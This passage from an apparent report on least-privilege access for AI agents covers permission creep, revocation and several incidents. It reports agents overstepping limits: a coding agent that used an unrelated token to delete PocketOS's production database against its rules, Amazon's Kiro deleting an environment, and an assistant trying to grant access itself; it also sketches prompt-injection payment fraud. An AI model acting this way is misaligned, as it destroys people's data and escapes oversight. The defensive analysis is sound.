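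Roles spread excess permissions faster because one edit reaches every agent that holds the role. If 30 agents share the "invoice processing" role and one of them needs to correct the ledger, adding that permission to the role gives it to the other 29 as well. Creating a separate role for that agent would avoid this, but it would add another role to maintain. Most organisations already have more groups and roles than employees, according to Ev Kontsevoy, who runs the access software company Teleport (InfoQ, 2026).

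Oso found a similar build-up in Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Salesforce recommends small sets of permissions that administrators can combine, but customers still managed more than 80% of access through profiles, which are large bundles of permissions. A profile gains permissions as the company adds workflows and integrations, and everyone assigned to that profile gets the new permissions.

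Vendors also write ready-made sets of permissions for agents. IAMTrail's *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy* (2026) tracks one that Amazon maintains. It lists 239 operations across 41 services and had reached its second version by 20 November 2026. IAMTrail rates its risk as medium because one operation reads settings where developers often store credentials. A company that relies on such a set lets Amazon choose its agent's permissions, and few customers are likely to compare 239 operations with what their agent does.

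### When the grant stays the same

An agent's access can grow even if nobody edits its permissions, for instance when someone saves payroll files in the invoice folder (see Section 2).

A grant can also broaden when the tool it covers gains access to more systems. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to use a reporting tool that reads the ledger, and another team later connects that tool to the personnel database. The agent can now ask the tool about salaries, even though the entry on its list hasn't changed. Kovalsky calls this "growth through inheritance", in which an agent picks up the access of whatever system it connects to. Each team approves its own connection, but nobody reviews the agent's combined access.

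Permissions for whole tools are especially likely to become too broad. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent use a GitHub tool to review one public issue. That approval may also give the agent access to every code repository the tool can reach. If the company later adds a confidential repository to the tool's account, the old approval covers it too.

An administrator who compares this year's permission list with last year's would find no difference in any of these cases.

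### The excess share

The excess share measures how much of an agent's access is unnecessary. If H is the set of permissions the agent holds and N is the set it needs:

excess share = (number of permissions in H but not in N) ÷ (number of permissions in H)

After a year, the invoice agent holds 14 permissions and needs six of them, so its excess share is 8/14, or 57%. The share can also rise without any new grants. If a clerk takes over writing to suppliers, the agent needs only five permissions, and the share becomes 9/14, or 64%.

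This measure gives every permission equal weight, although some matter more than others. With "change" on both the supplier register and the payment queue, a planted instruction could lead the agent to replace a supplier's bank details, draft a payment and release it. The check against the register would find nothing wrong, because the agent had altered the register. Removing just those two permissions would stop this attack, but it would lower the excess share only from 57% to 50% (6 of 12).

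The result also depends on how finely a system divides permissions. "Read, ledger" counts as one needed permission even if the ledger goes back ten years and the agent reads only the last 12 months. The excess share also stays the same if someone adds payroll files to the invoice folder, because the agent still holds and needs the same permission.

It is difficult to find out what an agent needs, so studies usually count the permissions that nobody used during a certain period. That count can include permissions an agent needs only rarely. The invoice agent emails suppliers only when something doesn't match, so after three months without a mismatch, its permission to send mail would look unnecessary. The count also leaves out permissions that an agent uses but doesn't need, for example when it corrects a supplier's record instead of reporting the error.

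### What companies have measured

The largest recent count of unused permissions covers people, not agents. Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, worked with the data security company Cyera to analyse 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions. They opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and 31% of the workers could change or delete sensitive data.

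Much of the 96% probably comes from people who never used an application. In most applications, only four in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Workers who did use an application left 83% of their permissions there unused. That figure is a better guide to how much unused access an agent would inherit, since a company has little reason to connect an agent to an account that nobody uses.

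Oso counts a permission as used if the person exercised it once. Someone who can read 1,000 documents and reads one counts as having used that permission, so the figures understate how much unused access people have to individual records. However, 90 days is too short to capture annual work, so some necessary permissions look unused. The companies in the sample already pay for tools to manage access or protect data, so others may have more unused access.

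Oso uses these results to argue that agents will turn dormant access into a security crisis, and it sells a product to prevent that. The concern is reasonable, because an employee is unlikely to use a permission they don't know about, while an agent may try many routes to finish a task. But the study didn't measure what agents do with inherited permissions, and the comparison between a team that opens 9% of its data in 90 days and an agent that reaches 100% in seconds is an illustration.

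Other vendors have published figures on accounts and credentials:

- **Accounts without an owner.** Veza, which sells software for reviewing access, found 824,000 accounts that matched nobody in companies' personnel records but still had active permissions. They made up 8% of all the accounts it examined, which implies a total of about 10 million.
- **Long-lived credentials.** Teleport found that 67% of organisations still use static credentials for AI, according to InfoQ. These organisations also had incident rates 20% higher, but that is a correlation, and companies with static credentials may have other weaknesses too.
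- **The number of machine accounts.** Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) surveyed more than 2,900 security decision-makers and reported 109 machine identities for every human one. These include AI agents, along with the accounts of ordinary programs.

In the Palo Alto Networks survey, most companies could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access or when their permissions would be revoked, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*. The companies expected to have 85% more agents in 12 months. The survey relied on managers' answers rather than measurements of the systems, and Palo Alto Networks sells identity security.

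These figures show that employees' accounts contain many permissions that nobody uses, which matters most for agents that borrow those accounts. The figures don't measure the share of unused permissions for agents. An agent with its own account could have a larger or smaller share, depending on how its administrator set up the account.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

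The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request that deleted the production database in nine seconds.

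The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. But from the start, the token also allowed every other operation in the company's Railway account, including deleting volumes. According to Crane, Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token. The extra permissions became dangerous because the token remained valid and was stored in a file the agent could read.

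Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a token could cover the whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. He accepts that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

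Abdelwahab's list shows that customers could limit where a token worked, but it mentions no way to limit one of these tokens to certain operations. That distinction decides whether a narrower token would have saved the database:

| Token | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|
| Whole account, as PocketOS had | Yes |
| Staging environment only | Probably not, unless staging and production shared the volume |
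| Production environment only | Probably yes |
| Custom domains only | No |

If the domains belonged to the production service, a token limited to staging couldn't have managed them. PocketOS would have needed a production token, which probably could have deleted the volume as well. Only a limit on which operations the token could perform would clearly have allowed the domain work and prevented the deletion. Crane now calls for tokens with such limits.

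Keeping the agent away from the file would have helped, but restricting the agent's own account wouldn't have, because the token worked for whoever presented it. NIST warned four months later that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find leftover credentials and use them to get more access.

Written instructions didn't stop the agent either. Crane says that both Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive actions. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and he presents this list as a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible explanation without having reasoned that way at the time.

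Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route, so a customer can undo a deletion even if the token was too broad.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers couldn't use the system for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers also hadn't required a second person's approval, which they normally would have for such changes.

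Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

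A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, but that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon didn't explain what the role was for or how it had become too broad. The cause might have been a hurried fix, a change to a shared role or a mistake in the original setup.

The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests, because an agent can make a bad decision and also have a role that lets it carry that decision out. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

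The newspaper and Amazon disagree more sharply about a second incident. The newspaper reported that another of Amazon's AI tools had been involved in an earlier disruption, and Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so Amazon was disputing which part of the company it affected.

If the Financial Times account is right, a role that couldn't delete the Cost Explorer environment would have prevented the outage. Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake supports this, because the narrower role would have stopped the person too. But some engineers may need to delete environments, and for them the solution would be to give Kiro fewer permissions than they have, using the intersection rule from Section 2. Peer review can also catch a bad change, but only if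 the reviewer notices it.

### Leftover access and attackers

The PocketOS and Amazon incidents were accidents, but attackers can use excess permissions too. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations, then searched the data for more credentials. According to Kovalsky, the tokens gave more access than any single workflow required, and companies rarely reviewed that access. With narrower tokens, the attackers could still have copied the data Drift needed for its work, but not the rest.

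Zhang and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that approvals left over from earlier tasks raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

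## Expiry, removal of unused permissions, and review

After a year, the invoice agent in the previous section held 14 permissions and needed six. A company can deal with the other eight in four ways. It can set end dates, lend a permission for a single occasion (temporary elevation), remove permissions the agent doesn't use, or have an owner review the list. No single method would have caught all eight:

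| Excess permissions | Why the agent had them | What would have removed them |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder: create, delete | The pilot | An end date on the pilot's last day |
| Payment queue: change | A clerk's holiday | An end date on the clerk's return |
| Supplier register: create, change | One outdated record | Temporary elevation for that record |
| Ledger: create, change | Another agent with the same role needed them | Removal for lack of use |
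| Outgoing mail: read | A weekly summary for a manager who has left | Review by an owner |

For the last row, a person has to notice that nobody wants the summary any more. A log of the agent's activity wouldn't help, because the agent still reads sent mail every week to write the summary.

### End dates and renewal

The person who makes a grant chooses its last day, and software reminds the owner shortly before. If the owner doesn't renew the grant, it stops working after that day. The owner therefore has to act to keep a permission rather than to remove it.

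This works best when the reason for the grant has a natural end, such as the clerk's return. For ongoing work, someone has to choose how long each grant lasts. Suppose a grant lasts L days, the owner renews it for as long as the work continues, and the work stops at a random point between renewals. The owner then renews it about 365/L times a year, and the grant outlasts the work by L/2 days on average:

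| Length of grant | Renewals a year | Average time the grant outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | Half a day |
| 7 days | 52 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 45 days |
| 365 days | 1 | 6 months |

If 30 agents each have six grants that expire weekly, their owners face 30 × 6 × 52 = 9,360 renewals a year. Short end dates therefore bring back the frequent prompts that people wanted to avoid when they clicked "always allow". Given how people handle frequent prompts (see Section 7), many owners would probably start renewing without looking, and the end dates would do little to limit access. The same is true if software renews the grants automatically.

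Companies can reduce the number of prompts by reserving short expiry periods for the permissions that could do the most harm. The invoice agent might have a year to read the supplier register but only a day to release payments while the clerk is away. Android similarly offers an "Only this time" option when an app requests location, microphone or camera access, according to Android Developers. Zhou and Zhang also suggest grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. A single renewal could then cover all six of the invoice agent's permissions.

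Even a well-chosen end date leaves an agent with some excess permissions. *CreepScope* (2026) measures this excess as the permissions an agent still has at a given moment but won't need for any remaining step. For example, once the invoice agent has compared the bank details on its last invoice of the day, it doesn't need the supplier register until the next morning. *CreepScope* can calculate the excess exactly because its simulated tasks follow a fixed list of steps. Administrators rarely have such a list, so they usually have to estimate.

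### Temporary elevation

With temporary elevation, an agent has a small standing set of permissions and requests anything else when it needs it:

1. The agent asks for one operation on one resource and gives a reason.
2. Someone other than the agent approves or refuses the request.
3. The system adds the permission for a short time or a single use.
4. The system removes the permission and logs what happened.

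For instance, when the outdated supplier record stopped the invoice agent's run, the agent received a role that let it change every supplier's record. It could have asked for permission to change only the outdated record for the next hour.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, gives the example of an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. The assistant receives permission only to submit one request for Emily to view that dashboard, and the permission expires if unused. If the connection fails and the assistant resends the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. If a designated approver accepts the request, a separate service checks that Emily is still eligible and then changes her access, using the details in the approved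 record rather than any from the assistant.

In a system without this separation, Vuppala's team had seen an assistant try to grant access itself within seconds of a tester saying that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request it was supposed to file. In Vuppala's design, the application refuses such a call because the assistant's connection can check access but not change it.

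An agent shouldn't be able to extend a temporary grant by reporting that someone has approved it or that the work isn't finished. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents a system for coding agents. The system ignores the agent's statements about approvals, test results and progress, and relies on records from trusted software instead. It logs every grant, refusal and removal with the task, target and reason.

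The main drawback of temporary elevation is delay. If the invoice agent needs an extra permission at 2 a.m., the run stops until someone can approve it, unless a fixed policy can decide. Approvers can also fall into the habit of agreeing. If the removal in step 4 fails, the temporary permission becomes a standing grant. An attacker who takes over the service that changes access can grant any permission. Temporary elevation therefore suits needs that are rare and specific. Some systems go further and issue all of an agent's permissions for one task at a time (see Section 11).

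### Removal by use

An administrator can also work out which permissions to remove from a record of what the agent does:

1. Log every call the agent makes for a set period, such as 90 days, including the operation and the resource.
2. Compare the log with the agent's grants and list the permissions it never used.
3. Propose a smaller set that covers the legitimate calls in the log.
4. Test the smaller set in report-only mode, in which the old grants still apply but the system records each call that the new set would have refused.
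5. Enforce the new set, and keep a copy of the old one in case someone needs to restore a permission.

This requires a log that separates the agent's calls from everyone else's. If the agent logs in as a clerk, permissions that only the clerk uses will look as if the agent needs them. Someone also has to investigate each refusal in step 4, and the excess permissions can still be misused until step 5.

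The biggest danger is removing a permission that the agent needs only rarely. The invoice agent reads the current ledger every day, but suppose the company keeps earlier years in a separate archive. The agent needs the archive only when a supplier sends an invoice for old work, to check whether the company has already paid. If this has a 1 in 365 chance of happening on any given day, the chance that a log of n days contains no such case is:

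P(missed) = (364/365)<sup>n</sup>

For a 90-day log, this is about 78%, so an administrator who followed the log would probably remove the agent's access to the archive. Even a 365-day log would miss the need 37% of the time. The risk falls quickly for permissions that the agent needs more often:

| Average need | Missed by a 90-day log | Missed by a 365-day log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day a year | 78% | 37% |
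| 4 days a year | 37% | 2% |
| 12 days a year | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

Thirty days of report-only testing after a 90-day log would lower the chance of losing such a permission only slightly, from 78% to 72%. If ten agents each had one such permission, about eight would lose it under the 90-day rule. Work on a fixed date, such as an annual clear-out, is easier to plan for because a full year's log always includes it.

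When the next old invoice arrives, the harm depends on how the agent's software responds to being refused access to the archive. If it stops, a clerk checks the archive and the company loses a few minutes. If it continues without the check, the agent may draft a second payment for the same work. Administrators therefore need to be especially careful about removing permissions that an agent uses for checks.

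A longer log isn't always better. If the agent deleted test invoices during its pilot ten months ago, a 365-day log counts the delete permission as used, but a 90-day log doesn't. Temporary elevation is probably better for the archive, since the agent needs access about once a year and a clerk can approve each request.

### Amazon's and Google's tools

Amazon's tool for this work is IAM Access Analyzer, where IAM stands for identity and access management. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* explains that it can turn up to 90 days of activity logs into a draft policy, which an administrator reviews and completes. The draft needs checking for several reasons:

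- It doesn't list individual operations on stored data, such as reading a file in Amazon's S3 storage.
- It leaves out the permission to pass a role to another service, because the log doesn't track it.
- The analysis includes calls that AWS refused, so the administrator should make sure that a forbidden action hasn't found its way into the draft.

Permissions from several policies add up, so attaching the new policy narrows access only if the administrator also removes the old, broad one. Since 2024, the tool has also recommended narrower versions of existing policies and provided links for deleting unused roles, keys and passwords (AWS, 2024).

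D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, measured how much access a log-based method can remove. In their example, a teacher lets assistants use every "get" operation on every file for a course. The log shows the assistants only downloading files from the autumn folder, so the software narrows the rule to downloads from that folder. It doesn't restrict the rule to the individual files in the log, because the assistants then couldn't open the next student's homework. The new policy allows every logged request and nothing that the old one refused.

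The researchers tried this on 11 real roles from colleagues' AWS accounts, with three months of logs for each. On average, it removed about three-quarters of the allowed operations. The broadest role went from 726 operations to 20, while one small role went only from four to two.

They then built policies from the first part of each log and tested them on the whole log. For six roles, policies based on the first 5% of requests allowed everything that came later. But for another role, a policy based on the first 10% allowed only 62% of all requests. Some of these logs began with creating resources and ended with deleting them, so the early requests didn't show that the role would need to delete anything. When based on the first half of the requests, all 11 policies allowed the full log. This is encouraging for regular work, but a three-month test can't reveal a permission that someone needs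 once a year.

Deriving a prohibition from a list of unused operations can block operations that are in use. D'Antoni and colleagues' first attempt produced a rule that denied everything, because the unused operations belonged to different services and the only pattern that covered them all was "any action". A more precise method fixed this and removed an average of 57% of operations from six roles.

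Google's equivalent suggests replacing a broad role with a narrower one. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the tool normally waits for 90 days of usage data. Customers can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for roles on a project, but the recommendations may be less accurate. To reduce the risk of removing permissions that are rarely used but still needed, the tool uses a machine learning model to find permissions that usually go together. If many customers use permissions A, B and C together, and an account has used only A and B, the model may recommend keeping C. This could keep a permission that the account needs but hasn't used recently, or one that an agent with an unusual job will never need.

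Google also counts a permission as used if an account only checks whether it has that permission. An agent that tests all its permissions at the start of each run would therefore make them all look necessary. The recommendations don't cover access control lists or grants with conditions, so an administrator has to check those separately. Google never applies a recommendation automatically.

### Android's automatic reset

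If someone doesn't use an app for a few months, Android automatically resets the permissions they granted through prompts, and the app must ask again. Google introduced this in Android 11 and later announced its extension to older versions (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). In May 2021, the Android Developers Blog reported that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in 14 days. Automatic removal can therefore work on a very large scale, although this figure doesn't show how many users wanted the permissions back.

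Google deliberately keeps "a few months" vague so that developers can't game the limit, as a spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021). Some apps are exempt, including certain ones that companies use to manage phones. Users can also exempt apps that work in the background, such as one that reports family members' locations. According to Android Developers' *App hibernation*, an app can also count as used when another app calls part of it, even if the user never opens it.

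Android's rule depends on whether anyone uses the app, not on whether the app uses each permission. Applied to the invoice agent, it would leave all 14 permissions in place because the agent runs every day. It would be more useful for finding abandoned agents, such as a pilot that nobody has run since spring.

### Learning permissions from an agent's logs

Less regular work requires a longer log. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) studied 4.7 million logged events from 38 people at a software company over 16 months. Active users performed an average of 66 different operations in the first month and 168 over the whole period, so one month of logs would have missed much of what they did later. The study excluded the accounts of ordinary programs because their activity was so consistent that good permissions were easy to derive. An agent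 could resemble either the people or the programs. The invoice agent has a fairly fixed routine, but a general office assistant may do something new every day.

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, derived rules from the logs of two applications built from several agents, one for research and one for IT support. They ran each application 60 times on ordinary requests, and their software learned which tools the agents used, in what order and with what arguments. It also learned limits such as the hours of the day when the agents normally worked. The researchers then tested the rules on new requests:

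| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 80 ordinary requests | The rules wrongly refused 8 |
| 20 misleading or malicious requests | The rules missed 2 |

In six other ordinary runs, the model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, and the rules caught these mistakes. Still, wrongly refusing one request in ten would be a nuisance. An agent that handled 40 invoices a day would stop about four times. Half of the wrong refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times, so looser limits on those might help.

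Turning examples into general rules is difficult. With only ten runs, the software produced a pattern for one tool that accepted any text, while 60 runs produced a much narrower one. Even with the longer log, a rule could still be too broad. Abaev and colleagues describe a sample rule as limiting a research agent to text files in two folders, but the last part of the printed pattern matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read text files in other folders.

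A log also records things the agent shouldn't have done. If a planted instruction led the invoice agent to email the ledger to a stranger, a rule based on that log might allow it again. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens while the software is learning, and suggest excluding rare events or having IT staff review them. Excluding rare events would remove a single attack from the log, but also the one legitimate visit to the archive.

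The log can be unreliable in other ways. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses past runs to judge where the information in a tool call should come from, but it relies partly on the agent to report those sources, and the paper doesn't treat these reports as fully trustworthy. A log kept by the ledger or payment queue is better evidence of what the agent did, though it can't show whether the agent should have done it.

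D'Antoni and colleagues guard against bad logs by using logs only to remove permissions. A bad log may then leave an excess permission in place, but it can't add a new one. *PRISM* (2026) raises two further objections to methods based on past access. A new agent has no history, and a log doesn't show whether an agent can still finish its task after losing a permission.

*Aletheia* (2026) tests this directly for coding agents. It runs a task with all the permissions requested in a project's rules, then removes individual permissions and runs the task again. If the agent still finishes, it probably didn't need the missing permission for that task. This can identify a permission that an agent uses out of habit, which would look necessary in a log. But the result depends on which tasks are chosen and what counts as finishing. The invoice agent could draft a payment without reading the ledger,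 so if the test checked only for a completed draft, ledger access would seem unnecessary even though the agent needs it to check for duplicate payments.

### Reviews by an owner

In an access review, an agent's owner receives a list of its permissions, decides which to keep, and has an administrator remove the rest. The owner needs the recorded reason and date of last use for each permission (see Section 5). Someone should then confirm that the removed permissions no longer work.

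ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* recommends that every agent in regular use have a named owner and a recorded purpose, and be reviewed according to its risk. It also recommends that an invoice agent need approval to change a supplier's bank details. The writer works for JumpCloud, which sells identity software. In the company's survey of 800 IT leaders, only 21% of organisations had controls for accounts that don't belong to people.

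If 30 agents each hold 14 permissions, a full review involves 420 decisions, or seven hours at one minute each. Reviewers may approve such a long list without reading it. In the experiments in Section 7, Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands that appeared late in a session. Those experiments tested prompts rather than access reviews, but the result is a reason for concern about long reviews.

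A shorter list should help. It could include only permissions that are new, unused or capable of serious harm, and leave the rest for an annual review. Google Cloud ranks its recommendations this way, with public access to data first and very broad roles second. The company can also let a permission expire if the owner doesn't answer. That would be risky for a permission such as reading the archive, so the owner should get a warning first.

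Even a careful reviewer who reads one permission at a time can miss a dangerous combination. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* discusses the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The invoice agent has all three with just the six permissions it needs, because it reads the ledger, opens invoices from outsiders and sends mail. The reviewer should therefore check what the permissions allow together. Here, the owner might give the mail and ledger permissions to separate agents.

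### Grants as versioned text

A company can keep its grants in text files under version control, which records who changed each line and when. Here is the grant from Section 5 in that form, with some tests added:

```
role:      invoice processing
resource:  payment queue, North subsidiary
allow:     read, create
limit:     drafts of up to £5,000
owner:     head of finance
reason:    clear the year-end invoices
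expires:   2027-03-31

must allow:
  create a £1,240 draft in North
must refuse:
  create a £6,000 draft in North
  release a draft in North
  create a draft in South
```

Suppose someone raises the limit to £50,000. A second person sees the old and new lines side by side and can ask for a reason before accepting the change. The first "must refuse" test also fails, because the agent could now create a £6,000 draft. Whoever makes the change has to edit that test too, so it's harder to broaden the grant by accident.

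Some checks can run before a change takes effect. For example, AWS can compare a proposed policy with a company's own security standards. D'Antoni and colleagues used an AWS tool to confirm that each of their new policies allowed less than the original. A company could use a similar comparison to flag every change that allows more than the current policy.

Other tests have to use the real system and the agent's own account, because a second role or an old policy may still allow a call that this file forbids. Vuppala recommends giving the agent the same user and the same urgent request, then letting it try to grant access directly. The application should refuse, and the user's permissions should not change. The payment queue test should use a dummy draft, since a failed test could release a real payment.

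The company should repeat these tests regularly, even if nobody edits the file. An administrator may change a permission directly in the payment system, or a colleague may move payroll files into a folder that the agent can read. The end date has no effect unless the payment system enforces it or another program removes the grant on that day. Tests cover only the calls that someone thought to include, so each incident or near miss should lead to a new test.

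The agent must not be able to edit the file or approve changes to it, for the same reasons it shouldn't control its saved approvals. Zhou and Zhang also suggest recording which version of a grant authorised each operation. If the finance department finds a suspicious £20,000 draft in February, it can look up which version allowed it, who approved that version and what reason they gave.

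## What happens when a grant is revoked

Suppose the head of finance finds the suspicious £20,000 draft at 10:00 and withdraws the invoice agent's permission to create payment drafts. The grant record changes immediately, but the agent may already have tokens, sub-agents and scheduled payments that keep working without another check of that record.

| Where the permission has spread | What stops | What may continue |
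|---|---|---|
| Grant record | Calls that depend on this grant, wherever a service reads the record | Access through another grant or role |
| Tokens already issued | New tokens, if the issuing server checks the grant | Calls with the old token until it expires |
| Cached decisions | Calls checked after the cache updates | Calls checked against the old answer |
| Sub-agents | Those whose authority came only from this grant, if the revocation reaches them | Those with their own credentials or another valid source of authority |
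| Queued operations | New submissions | Operations the service has already accepted |
| Copied data | Further reads, if the agent loses read access too | Any use of the copies |

### The grant record

The head of finance revokes a grant by filling in its "withdrawn on" field, and any service that then reads the record rejects it. The agent loses the permission only if no other grant provides it. If an older role also lets the agent create drafts in the North payment queue, the agent can still create them. An administrator who retires an agent on Google's cloud also has to delete its grants separately, because they remain after the agent is gone.

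*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, requires a server to stop listing a tool and reject calls to it as soon as the agent's grant is revoked. If the server only removed the tool from the list, it might still accept calls to it.

### Tokens already issued

Many services check that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, then allow whatever it covers, without reading the grant record on every call. If the invoice agent received a 60-minute token just before its grant was revoked at 10:00, the payment queue may accept that token until almost 11:00. At 20 calls a minute, the agent could make up to 1,200 calls after the revocation.

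Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a general formula for this exposure:

calls after revocation = call rate × (token lifetime + delay)

The delay is the time the revocation takes to reach the issuing server. If it is two minutes, the server could issue one more 60-minute token in that time, which raises the limit to 20 × 62 = 1,240 calls. These are worst cases. With no delay, a revocation at a random moment falls halfway through a token's life on average, which leaves 600 calls.

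Shorter tokens reduce the exposure but need more renewals. For an agent that makes 20 calls a minute all day, with no delay:

| Method | Most calls after revocation | Renewals or checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 1,200 | 24 |
| 15-minute token | 300 | 96 |
| 5-minute token | 100 | 288 |
| 1-minute token | 20 | 1,440 |
| Live check on every call | 0 | 28,800 |

An attacker who has stolen the token may make calls much faster than the agent does, so a cautious estimate uses the highest rate the service accepts. The number of calls is also a poor measure of the harm. PocketOS lost its production database to a single request, which even a one-minute token would have allowed. A company might therefore use short-lived tokens for reading the supplier register and a live check for releasing payments.

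A short token lifetime helps only if the issuing server checks the grant before each renewal. OAuth also has standard ways to cancel a token early and for a service to check whether a token is still valid, but both are optional. Cancelling a token has no effect on a service that doesn't check with the issuing server.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail. The agent receives a session token that only MiniScope accepts. For each call, MiniScope looks up the permissions stored for that session and, if they cover the call, forwards the request with the user's real credentials. The agent never receives those credentials, so it can't keep using them after a revocation.

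The 2025 version of MiniScope copied the user's lasting permissions at the start of each session, checked calls against the copy, and discarded it when the session ended. A user could withdraw a permission by editing the stored entry, but Michael and Roesner classify the system as allowing such changes only between sessions. Zhou and Zhang report that the 2026 version invalidates session tokens that depend on a revoked authorization, which would end the access during the session.

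### Live checks and outdated copies

A live check makes every call depend on the grant store. If the store is unavailable, the payment queue must either refuse all calls or accept them unchecked. Large systems keep copies of their permissions in many places to stay fast and available, and a copy may be slightly out of date.

Pang, Cáceres and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add something to the document. If the system checks Bob's next request against the old list, Bob can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob lost access. The same could happen if an administrator removed the invoice agent from a folder and a colleague then added salary details to a file in it.

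Zanzibar could prevent this by always consulting the newest data, but that would require slow communication between distant data centres. Instead, it attaches a time marker, called a zookie, to each version of the content:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie containing the time of that check.
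2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
3. When Bob tries to open that version, the application sends the zookie with its request, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least that recent.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so any list recent enough for step 3 reflects the removal.

This protects the new text, but Bob may still be able to open the previous version briefly, because Zanzibar can check that version against an older list. An application can prevent this by sending the zookie that Zanzibar returned when Alice removed Bob. Zanzibar always checks changes to content against the latest permissions, so the delay affects only reading.

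In a week of measurements from December 2018, about 99% of requests to Zanzibar, Google's authorization system, could use permissions more than ten seconds old, and the median response took about three milliseconds. A language model takes far longer than that to produce its next tool call, so a live check needn't slow an agent noticeably. But Google runs Zanzibar on more than 10,000 servers, and a smaller company's grant store may be slower or fail more often.

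### Sub-agents and shared agents

The invoice agent may have passed work to sub-agents that have their own tokens or keys. The simplest remedy is a cascade, which revokes everything below the agent that lost its permission. When someone deletes an agent, the identity system in *xChk* (2026) revokes all of that agent's descendants and their API keys. A cascade revokes the right agents if each agent has only one parent.

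Suppose an invoice agent and a purchasing agent both delegate to a supplier-checking agent, which delegates to a translation agent at another company. If the head of finance revokes only the invoice agent's delegation to the checker, a cascading revocation would disable the checker and the translator even though the purchasing agent still depends on them. If only the invoice agent had delegated to the checker, the checker and the translator should both lose their authority, but a cascade limited to the company's own systems would miss the translator.

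VERA revokes one delegation at a time and works out who has lost all authority as a result:

T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

G is the network of delegations, and e is the delegation withdrawn. The function reach returns every agent connected by a chain of valid delegations to a trusted starting point, such as the company's administrator. T(e) is therefore the set of agents that had a valid chain before e was withdrawn and have none afterward. In the first case, the checker and translator remain connected through the purchasing agent, so T(e) is empty. In the second, T(e) contains both.

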